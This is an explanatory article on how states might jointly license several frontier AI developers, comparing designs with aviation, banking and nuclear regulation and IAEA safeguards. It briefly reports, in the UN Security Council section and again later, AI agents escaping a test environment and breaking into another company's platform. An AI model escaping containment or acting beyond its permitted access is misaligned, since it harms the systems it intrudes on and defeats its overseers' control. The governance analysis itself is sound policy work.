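# International licensing of several frontier AI developers under common rules

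## What it means to license several frontier AI developers internationally

International licensing of frontier AI is a proposed arrangement in which states agree that nobody may develop the most capable AI systems without a licence, and several companies or state projects hold licences under the same safety rules. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist who shared the 2018 Turing Award and co-chairs the UN's scientific panel on AI, raised the idea in a briefing to the UN Security Council on 23 September 2026 (Stanciuc, 2026, *Yoshua Bengio urges UN Security Council to license frontier AI like nuclear power*).

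*Professor Yoshua Bengio's speech at the UN Security Council* named medicine, aviation and nuclear energy as models for licensing AI. Regulators license a drug in the first, an aircraft design in the second and a power plant in the third. Under the licence Bengio proposed, developers would have to show independent experts that a system is safe to train and safe to deploy, report all security incidents, and carry liability insurance. He wanted governments to adopt a common definition of an AI incident, a shared way of reporting one, and international agreements to guarantee AI that is "safe by design".

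In the speech, Bengio did not say who would issue the licence, how many developers could hold one, how powerful a system must be before its developer needs one, who would carry out inspections, or what would happen to a holder that broke the terms. He also left unclear whether the licence itself would be international. A reader could take him to want national regulators to license AI as they license medicines, with treaties covering only the technical safeguards.

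France convened the UN Security Council's first meeting on the safety risks of increasingly capable AI after a summer of incidents. According to Stanciuc's *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk* (2026), AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own) belonging to OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, escaped a test environment in July and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Hugging Face counted about 17,600 actions by the agents over five days. The chief executives of both companies spoke at the meeting, as did Dario Amodei of Anthropic, another leading developer. Sam Altman of OpenAI told the Council that labs in San Francisco could not make the most important decisions alone, according to Reuters' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful* (2026).

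Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026) reports that Altman asked for common standards for measuring capabilities and assessing risks, and that Amodei asked for evaluation and verification systems that states could use. A licensing regime would need both. It would also take away developers' freedom to train whatever they like, which standards and verification systems need not do. The Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026) reports that the White House science adviser warned at the same meeting against any drift toward "global governance".

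### Frontier AI, compute and licences

Frontier AI is commonly defined either by how dangerous a model could be or by how much computing power was used to train it. *Frontier AI Regulation*, Anderljung, Schuett and Trager's summary of a 2023 white paper, uses the first definition. It covers highly capable foundation models (models trained on broad data and adaptable to many tasks) that could have capabilities sufficient to severely threaten public safety and global security, such as designing chemical weapons or evading human control. Belfield (2025), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, defines the frontier as the models trained with the most computing power so far. The two definitions often pick out the same companies, but they can differ, since a smaller and more efficient model may turn out to be the more dangerous one. A frontier AI developer is a company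 or state project that trains or runs models at or near the highest capability reached at the time. Belfield expects international governance to concern the five to ten biggest companies in the world.

Compute is the computing work that goes into training or running a model. It is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single arithmetic steps such as adding or multiplying two numbers. A FLOP count measures the total work done, not how fast it was done. Belfield put the training compute of OpenAI's GPT-2 (2019) at 2 × 10²¹ FLOP and that of GPT-4 (2023) at 2 × 10²⁵, ten thousand times as much. According to Belfield, the standard compute threshold, above which governments give a model extra scrutiny, was 10²⁶ FLOP by 2024, five times GPT-4's training compute. Regulators find compute convenient because a developer can work out the figure before training starts, whereas dangerous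 capabilities often come to light only after training or even after release.

A licence is permission to do something that the law otherwise forbids. The issuer attaches conditions to it and can suspend or withdraw it. Belfield sketched how national rules might tighten in stages. At first, a company only has to notify the government that it plans a large training run. Later, it has to submit a risk assessment, perhaps as a safety case, which is a structured argument that the run is acceptably safe, like those nuclear operators prepare. Neither step is a licence, because the company may still go ahead without approval. Licensing begins when the regulator must approve the run beforehand and can refuse. Governments already require such approval for rocket launches and certain high-risk biological experiments. Lawfare noted that policymakers could also attach requirements to the hardware a developer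 assembles or to the deployment of the finished model.

Licences also differ in whether the issuer limits their number. Under open licensing, every applicant that meets the standard gets one, as with driving licences. Under limited licensing, the issuer fixes the number in advance, as some cities do with taxis, and may have to turn away qualified applicants. "Licensing frontier AI" could mean either, and the politics of the two are very different.

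### Why competitors might cut safety

An invented example helps distinguish the options. Suppose two rival states, Norland and Sorland, are home to all the world's frontier developers. Norland has two companies, Alder and Birch, and Sorland has one, Cedar. All three want to train a model much stronger than any that exists, and each would need six months of testing and security work to be reasonably sure its model was safe. A company that skips this work releases six months sooner, which is a long time in this industry. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) put the lead of American models over Chinese ones at around seven months.

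Alder's managers may sincerely want to run the tests, but they expect whoever releases first to win customers, investors and staff, and they cannot see what Birch and Cedar are doing internally. If Birch skips the tests and Alder does not, Alder falls half a year behind and the world gets an untested model anyway. If Birch runs the tests, Alder can get ahead by skipping them. Managers at Birch and Cedar can reason the same way about their rivals. Much of the damage from a bad failure would fall on people outside the company, so the company's own expected losses understate the harm a shortcut could cause. The governments of Norland and Sorland also have a reason to overlook skipped tests, since neither wants the other to have the stronger AI.

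So all three may drop tests that each would have preferred everyone to keep. People in the debate call this a race, meaning competition in which each developer puts less effort into safety because it fears another will get ahead. Companies can compete hard on price or quality without racing in this sense.

Bengio rejected the companies' claim that they are trapped. He told the Council that the race was "not a law of nature" and that the companies could slow down if they chose, though he added that nobody should count on them to do so. He is right on both points in the invented case. Nothing physically prevents Alder from taking its six months, but it has no assurance that Birch and Cedar will take theirs. Supporters of common licensing hope that a shared rule, backed by inspection, would provide that assurance.

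### Four other arrangements

A single joint developer would replace the rival developers. States would pool their chips, money and researchers in one project, and Alder, Birch and Cedar would stop training their own frontier models. Belfield proposed a partial version, a public-private partnership between the United States and its allies, and argued that it could be safer and more legitimate than megaprojects run by large companies or single states. If Norland built something similar with its allies, Cedar would be outside it, at least until the two states reached an agreement.

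A halt would forbid the stronger model to everyone, however good one company's safety evidence was. Alder, Birch and Cedar could still sell their existing models. Finke studied a milder measure, a treaty that caps the compute used for training until certain conditions hold and the parties raise the cap. The three companies could still improve their models with better data and algorithms. But the cap would restrict all three equally until the states raised it, whereas a licensing authority could let Alder start in March and make Cedar wait until its evidence was good enough.

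Purely national rules would leave each state to decide for its own companies. The United States moved toward such rules in June 2026, when the Trump administration effectively restricted the deployment of Anthropic's most advanced models and asked OpenAI to hold back another. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* calls the result a de facto licensing scheme. Norland's rules can bind Alder and Birch but not Cedar. If Norland insisted on the full six months while Sorland let Cedar release at once, Alder and Birch would soon complain to Norland's ministers that the law was giving the lead to a foreign rival.

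Under voluntary pledges, all three companies could promise the six months, but each would be free to break its word. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) describes a voluntary arrangement from August 2026 in which leading companies agreed to let the US government review frontier models on terms that the public could not read. In September, six companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, signed a White House accord on voluntary safety measures that had no formal enforcement mechanism, according to Reuters' *Around 400 researchers call for international body to enforce safety standards* (2026). The researchers, including Bengio, argued in an open letter that voluntary commitments were not enough and asked for an international body to set containment standards and keep a registry of significant security incidents. That body would still do less than a licensing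 body, which grants or refuses permission. If Birch had only made a pledge and released after two months, Alder and Cedar could complain, but no regulator could use the pledge to stop it.

Under international licensing, each of the three companies could train its stronger model once it met the same standard. Alder might pass straight away, Birch after repairs and Cedar not at all. Inspectors would work in both states, and a company that cheated could lose its licence whichever state it came from. Under open licensing, the world might end up with three stronger models. If the two states agreed to issue only two licences, one company would go without even if all three passed.

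Similar proposals predate Bengio's speech. Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023) proposed extending a regime of standards, licensing and liability to the global level. Belfield proposed an International AI Agency to harmonise and monitor states' rules, with access to advanced chips as the reward for taking part.

### Two aims that pull against each other

Supporters of this arrangement want to keep several developers so that no single company or state holds all the power that the strongest AI may bring. They want common rules so that the developers do not race. Bengio told the Council that power concentration is one of three global threats, alongside catastrophic misuse and loss of control, and that the race threatens every nation.

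It is hard to get more of one without giving up some of the other. If Alder alone held a licence, it would have no licensed rival to fear, but Norland would be home to the most capable AI in the world, and Sorland would have strong reason to build its own in secret. With all three companies licensed, Sorland has Cedar and customers have a choice, but each company again fears falling behind, and there are more data centres to inspect and more places where a model could be stolen. Stricter common rules can reduce that fear. But if the rules set how fast each company may move and how much compute it may use, the three companies start to behave like one, and whoever writes the rules gains much of the power that was supposed to stay divided.

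The companies may try to shape the rules. In their white paper, Anderljung and colleagues listed regulatory capture, in which an industry comes to steer its own regulator, among the problems they had not solved. Some of them worked at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Microsoft, and the group told readers that it was healthy to be suspicious for that reason.

### What a design has to settle

Anyone drafting such a regime for Norland and Sorland would have to answer at least the following.

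- Who issues the licence: a world agency, each state under shared rules, or some group of states acting together?
- What does Alder need permission for? It might be assembling the chips, training the model, using it inside the company or selling it, and the drafters must also say at what level of compute or capability the duty begins.
- Which safety standard applies, and how do two states that distrust each other revise it when the technology changes?
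- What may inspectors see at Cedar, and how does Sorland know that they will not carry its secrets to Alder?
- How many licences are there, and who goes without if more companies qualify than the number allows?
- Does each holder also get a compute quota, meaning a ceiling on the compute it may use in a given period, and may it sell what it does not use?
- How can the three cooperate on safety without also fixing prices or shutting out newcomers?
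- Who can take away Cedar's licence if Sorland, the state that vouches for it, refuses to go along?
- What happens when a fourth developer appears in a country that never joined, or when a member leaves in order to seize a lead?
- With all of this in place, would Alder, Birch and Cedar still have reason to cut their six months short?

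## Who would issue the licence

An international agency could license frontier AI companies itself, or it could certify states, which would then license their own companies. A third option is for national regulators to issue all the licences and agree by treaty to recognise one another's. The choice determines who reads a company's safety evidence, whose inspectors enter its data centres and who can order it to stop training.

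Suppose Alder, one of Norland's two companies, applies in January for permission to train its stronger model. The application describes the data and chips Alder will use, the tests it will run and its precautions against theft.

### An international agency that licenses companies

Under direct licensing, Alder applies to the agency rather than to a ministry in Norland. The agency's staff assess the application, its inspectors visit the data centre, and its board grants or refuses the licence. Cedar, in Sorland, deals with the same staff and board. If inspectors find that Alder has skipped a test, the agency can suspend the licence. The agency has no police, so if Alder keeps training anyway, Norland's authorities have to shut down the run.

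The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) wants a halt to the most powerful AI rather than a licensing system, but its *Summary* (2026) describes a treaty that would require international approval for some training runs. The treaty would ban training above one compute threshold and require approval for runs between that threshold and a lower one. The developer would report its code, data and estimated compute to an international technical body. American and Chinese inspectors at the site would both have to approve the run, and the technical body would then monitor it. Members of an executive council could veto the body's decisions.

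In the invented case, Alder would need approval from both a Norland inspector and a Sorland inspector. Neither state would have to trust the other's regulator, which is an advantage when the two are rivals. But Sorland's inspector could delay Alder's application for months to help Cedar catch up, and Norland's could do the same to Cedar.

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) gives two reasons for not centralising inspection. The first is secrecy, because inspectors may have to learn how a company builds its models to judge whether they are safe, and the group thought those techniques would probably spread if an international body scrutinised the leading firms. The second is delay, because an agency modelled on nuclear oversight would refer violations to the UN Security Council, where the great powers bargain over them. The delay objection is weaker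 against an agency that can suspend a licence on its own authority, but the secrecy objection applies to any foreign inspector.

### An organisation that certifies states

An alternative proposal is an International AI Organization that would certify each state's laws and regulator, and leave the state to license companies. To certify a state, the organisation would check whether it had written the international standards into its law and whether its regulator could reliably enforce them.

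Alder would therefore apply in its own country. Trager and colleagues outlined three national licences, and Alder's project would need all of them. The first is for Alder as a company, which must show that its systems are secure and that it has followed the rules in the past. The second is for the planned model. Alder submits the training procedure, data and hardware in advance, and either Alder or an outside assessor examines the risks. The third is for the data centre operator, which may not supply computing power to an unlicensed company or project.

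Norland's regulator makes all these decisions, carries out inspections and can stop the run. The international organisation does not need to see Alder's application. It examines the regulator and can withdraw Norland's certificate if it finds that the regulator approves applications without proper scrutiny, but it cannot stop Alder.

Norland would want to keep its certificate to protect its trade. Participating states would ban imports of any product whose supply chain included AI from an uncertified state. If Norland lost its certificate, Alder could not sell its model in Sorland, and a Norland carmaker that had used the model to design a car could not sell the car there either. Participating states could also refuse to export advanced chips to Norland. Even if Norland kept its certificate, exporters could refuse to supply chips on other grounds.

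Sanctions often fail because each government would rather others bore the cost of imposing them. Trager and colleagues suggested that every state should have to write the trade bans into its own law before it could be certified. The bans would then take effect unless a government changed its law, and changing it would endanger that government's certificate. They admitted that this stricter version would be harder to launch, and that if one or a few large markets left, others could follow. They also thought the bans compatible with world trade law, which allows restrictions for safety and national security so long as they do not discriminate arbitrarily. However, they noted that lawyers dispute whether that law covers AI.

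An import ban is harder to enforce on a model than on a car, because a model can cross a border over the internet, and the group conceded that export controls would have to develop to cope with software. An import ban also matters little to a government that wants the model for its own army. Withholding chips hurts more because, as Belfield points out, a company needs each new generation of chips to stay at the frontier. But the chips already in Alder's data centre would go on working, and a frontier training run takes only months. Certification therefore gives Norland a strong reason to build a good regulator over several years, but it is a poor way to stop a dangerous run at short notice.

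### What the proposal takes from aviation, shipping and banking

The model for this is the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency with 193 member states. ICAO writes the standards for pilots' licences, but national authorities issue the licences. ICAO audits those authorities and publishes how far each state complies. It leaves penalties to its members. The US aviation regulator, for example, can bar a non-compliant country's airlines. The International Maritime Organization (IMO) audits states in a similar way for shipping. Ports in other countries can turn away or detain ships from a non-compliant state, and a ship that has called at such a state's ports may face expensive inspections at its next stop.

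The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which sets rules against money laundering and terrorist financing, assesses whether a state's authorities achieve eleven defined outcomes as well as whether the right laws exist. It puts states with weak controls on a "black" or "grey" list. AI licensing would need a similar test, because a state could pass an excellent licensing law and then give its regulator too few staff to enforce it.

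Trager and colleagues cite two results in favour of these regimes. Civil aviation accidents fell from 41 in 1944, when governments founded ICAO, to 23 in 2019, even though passenger numbers grew many thousandfold. In 2022, 76 percent of countries complied with FATF's recommendations, up from 36 percent in 2012. It is hard to credit ICAO alone for the fall in accidents, because engines, aircraft and air traffic control improved enormously over those 75 years. The FATF figure is better evidence that listing states changes what their governments do, but it measures compliance with the rules. Trager and colleagues acknowledge that trends in money laundering itself are hard to assess.

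A bigger difference between AI and these industries is the rivalry between states. The great powers all want aircraft to land safely, and none of them loses much when a rival's airline improves. With AI, Trager and colleagues expected some states to use monitoring to learn what a rival's best companies could do. For that reason they left open whether the certifying organisation should be a UN agency, an independent non-profit or a partnership of governments, companies and civil society. They suggested reserving board seats for the states with the most advanced AI industries at the time, while still giving other states a voice.

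They also proposed letting small states that could not afford their own regulator ask the organisation to inspect their companies. The state would still have to impose any penalty.

### Designs that give international bodies more power

Belfield's International AI Agency falls between certifying states and licensing companies. Norland's regulator would still approve or halt Alder's run, but the agency would write the common standards and monitor companies and data centres as well as governments. If the agency found Norland non-compliant, the states that make advanced chips would stop supplying them to Norland under a proposed companion treaty, the Secure Chips Agreement.

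Belfield's plan puts on-site inspection last, after years of joint testing and remote monitoring. He notes that the international nuclear agency took thirteen years from its founding to settle its model inspection agreement. Frontier AI would look very different after that long. Belfield also thought the most likely members were the United States and its allies, without China. In the invented case, that would be a club around Norland without Cedar, so Alder's managers would have no more assurance about Cedar than before.

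The Conditional AI Safety Treaty would give more power to an international body. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) proposed that any developer above a compute threshold should have to undergo audits of its models, information security and internal governance. A network of national AI safety institutes, the government bodies that several states have set up to test advanced models, would oversee the audits and could pause development if it judged the risks unacceptable. Because the network would include foreign institutes, it could order Alder to stop even if Alder had satisfied everyone in Norland.

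That would be a big step for bodies that mostly test and advise. Scholefield and colleagues themselves report the British institute's 2024 view that evaluations could not yet certify a system as safe. An order to pause would therefore rest partly on the institutes' judgement, which the company's government could dispute. The power may also be too broad for licensing. *New AI safety treaty paper out*, an announcement from Existential Risk Observatory, the organisation behind the proposal, describes a plan to pause AI when the institutes find its risks unacceptable. A licensing authority would also need to be able to stop Birch while letting Alder carry on.

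Craig Martin and Michael Kelly published a two-part article in November 2026. *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)* argued that mutual restraint is the rational choice for both the United States and China. *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)* argued that states can constrain frontier development and deployment in ways that permit verification, reporting and independent audit. If they are right, any issuer could obtain the evidence it needs, but somebody must still have the authority to act on a bad audit. Sorland might learn that Alder had skipped its tests and be unable to do anything until Norland's regulator acted.

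### National regulators that honour one another's licences

Mutual recognition would require the fewest new institutions and procedures. Alder, a developer in Norland, would apply to Norland's regulator, and Sorland would treat the resulting licence as if its own regulator had issued it. Norland's regulator would also carry out the inspections, so Alder's secrets would stay in Norland. Only that regulator could stop the training run.

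Aviation works partly this way. Trager and colleagues note that Chinese law accepts foreign airworthiness certificates and crew licences if the issuing state's requirements are at least as strict as ICAO's minimum standards. They also describe the International Electrotechnical Commission, a standards body for electrical goods. Its testing organisations review one another's work, and it forbids states to repeat a test that another member has done. A treaty on AI could combine these ideas by setting a common minimum standard, having regulators check one another's work and forbidding repeat tests.

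If states recognised each other's licences without a common minimum standard, Alder could move to the most lenient state and get a licence valid everywhere. Sorland could do little about a licence it distrusted except refuse to honour it, as states do in aviation. In 2015 Britain stopped flights to and from the Egyptian resort of Sharm el-Sheikh after an airliner that had taken off there crashed in the Sinai desert. Stopping flights protects British passengers, but refusing to recognise Alder's licence would only keep Alder's product off the market in Sorland. It would not protect Sorland from a model that got out during testing, as OpenAI's agents did in July. Import bans under a certification scheme have the same weakness.

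### When the state owns the developer

If Sorland owned Cedar, Sorland's regulator would be licensing its own state's company under certification, and the minister who wants the model by summer might also appoint the regulator. Trager and colleagues quote Hans Blix, a former head of the International Atomic Energy Agency, who compared the agency's work to the inspection of lifts. He said that a sign saying the owner of the house had done the inspection might not have the same credibility.

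The certifying organisation could insist on a regulator whose budget and appointments the ministry that runs Cedar did not control. It could also check whether the regulator had ever refused Cedar anything, but if it hadn't, outsiders would find it hard to tell whether the regulator was weak or Cedar was careful. Trager and colleagues confined their scheme to civilian AI and excluded systems built under direct state authority for sensitive purposes such as defence and intelligence. Sorland could therefore also avoid certification by moving Cedar's run to its defence ministry and telling the certifiers that it was outside their remit.

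Mutual recognition does worse, because Norland would have to rely on the owner's assessment of its own product's safety. Under the Conditional AI Safety Treaty, much would depend on whether Sorland's own institute could block a pause. Direct licensing works best, since outsiders would judge Cedar as they judge Alder, provided that Sorland let them in and could not veto their findings.

A workable compromise would keep certification for most companies and require outside inspection of any developer that a state owns. Trager and colleagues mention a similar option, in which states make access to their markets or chips depend on international monitoring of individual firms, but they warn that such demands would be controversial. Sorland would probably object, with some justification, that Alder deserved the same treatment because Norland's government may depend heavily on it, even though it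 is a private company.

Even this assumes that Sorland will accept limits on a technology it may see as military. Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager (2024), in *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence*, found no clear example of major powers restricting the development of a powerful military technology that had no ready substitute. They thought it was too soon to say whether verified limits were more feasible than denying the technology to other states or giving it to an international monopoly.

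### When a company works in three states

Alder could also have its headquarters in Norland, train its model in a rented data centre in a third country, Westmark, and sell it in Sorland. Under direct licensing, one licence still covers the project, as long as Westmark has joined and admits the inspectors.

Under certification, Norland licenses the company and Westmark licenses the data centre, but either could claim the right to license the model. Belfield's version of national regulation covers systems trained on a state's territory or by companies headquartered there, so both regulators would have a claim. If both exercise that claim, Alder faces two sets of tests. Belfield expected companies to press for common standards partly to avoid repeating expensive training runs for different regulators. The model goes unchecked if each regulator assumes that the other has checked it.

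The import rule gives Sorland some protection because it covers the whole supply chain. Norland and Westmark would both need certificates before Alder could sell in Sorland. If Westmark lost its certificate halfway through the run, Alder could end up with a model it could not sell in Sorland, so it would have good reason to choose its data centre carefully.

Mutual recognition suits the company best, since Norland's licence would be valid in all three places. It suits Sorland least, because people there would use the model and their regulator would have promised not to test it again.

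Even under a treaty, the state where a company is headquartered might still act alone. For example, the US government's restrictions of June 2026 took two American models offline worldwide for 18 days, as Rasser (2026) recounts in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*. A treaty could at least name one lead regulator for each training run, give the state that hosts the chips its own power to stop the run, and require both to share their findings with the states where the company sells its models.

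## How nuclear power is licensed and inspected, and what carries over to AI

Two separate systems govern civilian nuclear power, and people who want to treat AI the same way often confuse them. National regulators license reactors to prevent accidents. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) in Vienna checks that states do not divert nuclear material from civilian use to weapons. It does not license reactors and cannot order one to shut down. The heise online article *Zahlen, bitte! 350 inspectors for global nuclear safety* has "safety" in its title, but the inspectors it describes work for the IAEA, and their job is to catch diversion rather than prevent meltdowns.

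Bengio's comparison with nuclear energy, taken literally, points to national regulators. The politician in AFP's *Candidate for UN chief calls for AI regulation akin to nuclear weapons* (2026) wanted regulation closer to the IAEA's work. An AI regime could borrow from both systems, but the two depend on different facts about the technology.

### Licensing a reactor

The traditional American procedure has two stages. A company that wants to build a reactor first applies to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) for a construction permit. It submits a preliminary safety analysis that describes the site, the design and what would happen in accidents such as a broken cooling pipe or a loss of outside power. The NRC's engineers question the company about the analysis, a standing committee of outside experts reviews it, and the commission holds a hearing. The permit lets the company build the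 plant. To run it, the company needs an operating licence, for which it must submit a final analysis of the plant as built, along with emergency plans and the limits within which it will run the reactor. Since 1989, companies have also been able to apply for both permissions at once. Inspectors then check that the finished plant matches the approved design before the company loads any fuel.

The operating limits are part of the licence. If an emergency pump fails, the operator typically has a fixed number of hours or days to repair it before it must shut the reactor down. The NRC posts resident inspectors at each plant, who have offices on site, go where they like without notice, watch repairs and read the logs. It reassigns them after some years so that they do not get too close to the plant's staff. In 1987 the NRC ordered the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania to shut down after learning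 that control room operators had slept on duty.

Much of this could carry over to national licensing of AI. Norland's regulator could give Alder one permission to train its model and another to use it, and place embedded evaluators (outside assessors with lasting, employee-like access) in Alder's offices. The safety analysis is harder to copy. Engineers can calculate how hot a reactor core will get if a pipe breaks, but nobody can calculate before training what a model will be able to do. NRC reviews have also often taken years, for plants that may run 40 years or more, whereas Alder's training run takes months and its model may be out of date within a year.

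International law adds little to national licensing. Under the 1994 Convention on Nuclear Safety, each member promises to license its plants and to keep its regulator separate from the bodies that promote nuclear power. Every three years the members report on how they meet these duties, send written questions about one another's reports, and answer them at a meeting in Vienna. The convention provides for no inspectors and no penalties, so a government that neglects safety faces little more than critical questions from other members. After the Fukushima accident of 2011, Switzerland proposed an amendment to push older plants towards the safety goals of new ones. The members could not agree on it and in 2015 adopted a declaration without legal force instead. The certification scheme that Trager and colleagues proposed for AI would be much stricter, because a state that failed its review could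 lose trade.

The IAEA supports national regulators with voluntary safety standards, which it calls a global reference, and sends review teams to regulators and plants when governments invite them. The IAEA's *The Agency's Programme and Budget 2026–2027* (2025) sets aside only €12.2 million in 2026 for the safety of nuclear installations, compared with €171.4 million for nuclear verification, which is mostly work against the diversion of nuclear material. It lists €203,263 of support for the convention's review meetings as still unfunded.

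### How operators came to inspect one another

In March 1979 a stuck valve and confused operators led to a partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. A similar valve had stuck at an Ohio plant eighteen months earlier. The operators there understood the problem in time, but the lesson never reached Three Mile Island. Before the end of the year American utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to share such lessons and to judge one another's plants. Roughly every two years, an INPO team spends about two weeks at a plant, watching people work, and grades the plant. The team includes staff on loan from other utilities. INPO gives its report to the utility's chief executive and keeps it from the public, but the chief executives learn how they compare at a yearly meeting.

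Utilities had several reasons to accept this. A presidential commission had criticised the industry as well as the regulator, and stricter rules were coming. Executives also saw that another bad accident could close every plant in the country. The reports were confidential, so staff could speak frankly. The utilities' mutual insurer eventually tied its premiums to INPO's grades. Most utilities were regional monopolies, so managers could show visitors how their plants worked without losing customers.

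INPO had no power to close a plant, and for years its criticism of Peach Bottom's management had little effect. After the NRC used its own power to shut the plant, INPO repeated its criticism, and the utility's most senior executives left in 1988.

The 1986 Chernobyl explosion in Soviet Ukraine persuaded nuclear operators elsewhere that an accident abroad could ruin them too. In 1989, during the Cold War, Soviet and Western operators founded the World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO) in Moscow. Its teams review plants worldwide, also in confidence. This is an encouraging precedent for getting American and Chinese AI developers to learn from each other's failures.

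The effect of peer review on safety is less clear. Unplanned shutdowns at American reactors fell from several per reactor each year around 1980 to fewer than one, but the NRC was tightening its own rules at the same time. The company that ran the Fukushima plant was a member of WANO at the time of the accident.

AI developers share the utilities' strongest motive for peer review, since a disaster at Birch would lead regulators to crack down on Alder as well. But unlike utilities with regional monopolies, AI developers compete with one another, and Birch's engineers could learn a great deal about Alder's methods during a two-week visit. A peer review body for AI would probably need its own full-time reviewers instead of rivals' employees, and the backing of a regulator that could stop a training run.

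### How safeguards work

Safeguards, the IAEA's checks against diversion, start with a declaration. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, states without nuclear weapons must declare all their nuclear material and describe the facilities that hold it. In the five states whose nuclear weapons the treaty recognises, including the United States and China, the agency covers only selected facilities, as Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024* explains. According to NTI, an American non-profit that works on nuclear security, the agency tries to verify that a declaration is both correct and complete. Inspectors can check correctness by visiting to see whether the declared material is there. To check completeness, they must satisfy themselves that the state has nothing undeclared anywhere in its territory.

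Each facility keeps accounts of its material. Usually once a year, its staff also make a physical count and compare it with the books:

material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

Suppose a plant starts the year with 300 kg of plutonium, receives 200 kg and ships 150 kg. Its books should then show 350 kg. If a count finds only 349 kg, 1 kg is unaccounted for, and the cause may be measurement error, plutonium stuck in the pipes or theft. Inspectors examine the books, count and weigh items themselves, and send samples to IAEA laboratories, where chemists check whether they match the state's records. Large plants are the hardest to check. If a plant handles 8,000 kg of plutonium a year and measures it to within 1 percent, the error could reach 80 kg, enough for about ten bombs.

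Between visits, the agency relies on cameras and on seals that reveal tampering. If a seal is intact, inspectors do not need to measure the container's contents again. When the agency's head spoke in June 2026 about returning to Iran, the first task he named was checking seals, according to Kelly (2026), *Iran deal grants access to nuclear inspectors, IAEA chief says*.

Most inspections are routine. Inspectors visit declared facilities, where they see the records and certain agreed points in the plant. If the agency considers a state's information inadequate, it can ask for a special inspection, which may include places the state has not declared. It has rarely done so, and North Korea refused such a request in 1993.

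In 1991, after the Gulf War, inspectors in Iraq discovered a large secret weapons programme, part of it on the same site as facilities they had been visiting for years. The agency responded with the Additional Protocol of 1997, an extra agreement that states can choose to accept. A state that accepts it must also declare its uranium mines, research on the nuclear fuel cycle, manufacture of equipment such as centrifuges, and every building on its nuclear sites. Inspectors can usually visit with 24 hours' notice, or two hours for a building on a site where they are already working, and they can take swabs to look for traces of undeclared work.

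By June 2025, 144 states had such a protocol in force, according to the IAEA. Even with the wider access, the agency often does not conclude that a state has declared all its nuclear material. Energy Jobline's *IAEA Applied Safeguards for 190 States* (2025) reports that 137 states had both a comprehensive agreement and a protocol in 2024, and that the agency concluded for only 75 of them that all nuclear material was in peaceful use. For another 61, it could conclude this only about the material they had declared.

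### Significant quantities and timely detection

The agency plans its inspections around the "significant quantity", roughly the amount of material from which someone might make a bomb, allowing for losses during manufacture. It is 8 kg for plutonium and, for highly enriched uranium, 25 kg of uranium-235, the isotope that sustains the chain reaction. Uranium is highly enriched when at least 20 percent of it is uranium-235.

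Detection is timely if it comes before the state could finish turning the material into a weapon. Converting plutonium metal takes one or two weeks, spent reactor fuel one to three months, and low-enriched uranium up to a year. The agency's standard goal is to detect a missing significant quantity within one month for fresh plutonium or highly enriched uranium, three months for spent fuel, and a year for low-enriched uranium. A well-prepared state with plutonium metal could therefore finish a weapon before the agency expects to notice the loss. *Adequacy of IAEA’s Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* traces the figures to an advisory group that proposed them in 1977 as provisional guidelines for planning, and the agency accepted them on those terms.

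The IAEA had €171.4 million in its regular budget for 2026 and wanted donors to fund further verification projects and equipment, which would bring the total to €223.7 million. IAEA Bulletin's *Safeguards* put the safeguards staff at around 870, including about 275 inspectors who regularly visited sites; heise online gives a newer figure of 350 inspectors. In 2025 the agency carried out nearly 3,000 field checks, maintained nearly 1,400 cameras and verified more than 24,000 seals, according to Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026).

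That is a small budget for a worldwide inspection system, and it is shrinking in real terms because member states have refused to raise it in line with prices. G-77 and China (2026), speaking for developing countries, described this as a cut of 3.8 percent a year. The EU (2026) warned that this could not continue while the amount of material under safeguards kept growing. By the EU's count, members had also left €124.2 million of their 2025 contributions unpaid, nearly a third of the total. An AI agency could expect similar funding problems, and it would have to hire from the same small pool of experts as the companies it inspected.

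### From uranium to chips

The case for an "IAEA for AI" rests on five claims about nuclear weapons. The weapons need a scarce physical input, which states produce and handle at a few large sites and which inspectors can measure. Civilian users don't need that input in the form that bombs require. A state that diverts it needs time to build a weapon, during which others can react. If the same is true of advanced chips, governments can control frontier AI by counting chips and monitoring data centres.

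*Do We Want an “IAEA for AI”?* (Wasil, 2024) adds a political condition. States agreed to create the IAEA after the atomic bombs of 1945 had made the danger plain, whereas experts were still arguing about whether and how AI might cause a catastrophe. The incidents of summer 2026 have probably made the danger from AI clearer, but they were not comparable to Hiroshima.

The scarcity of suppliers is the strongest part of the comparison. According to Belfield, between 6 and 59 manufacturers make each of the sensitive goods that nuclear exporters jointly control, while many steps in the AI supply chain have only one to three. Some chips are still smuggled. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) cites a network that moved at least $160 million worth of restricted chips between October 2024 and May 2025. At perhaps $30,000 each, that is around 5,000 chips, which is a serious breach of the controls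 but far too few for a frontier training run.

However, controlling chips restricts AI less than controlling plutonium restricts bombs. A state that hands over the plutonium in a bomb has given up the bomb, but a developer that hands over the chips used to train a model can keep its weights, the numbers that training produces, and run it on far fewer chips. Physics also keeps the amount of plutonium in a bomb within a fairly narrow range, while AI developers keep getting more out of the same hardware. Gomes cites a 280-fold fall in the cost of running a model as good as GPT-3.5 in the two years to October 2024.

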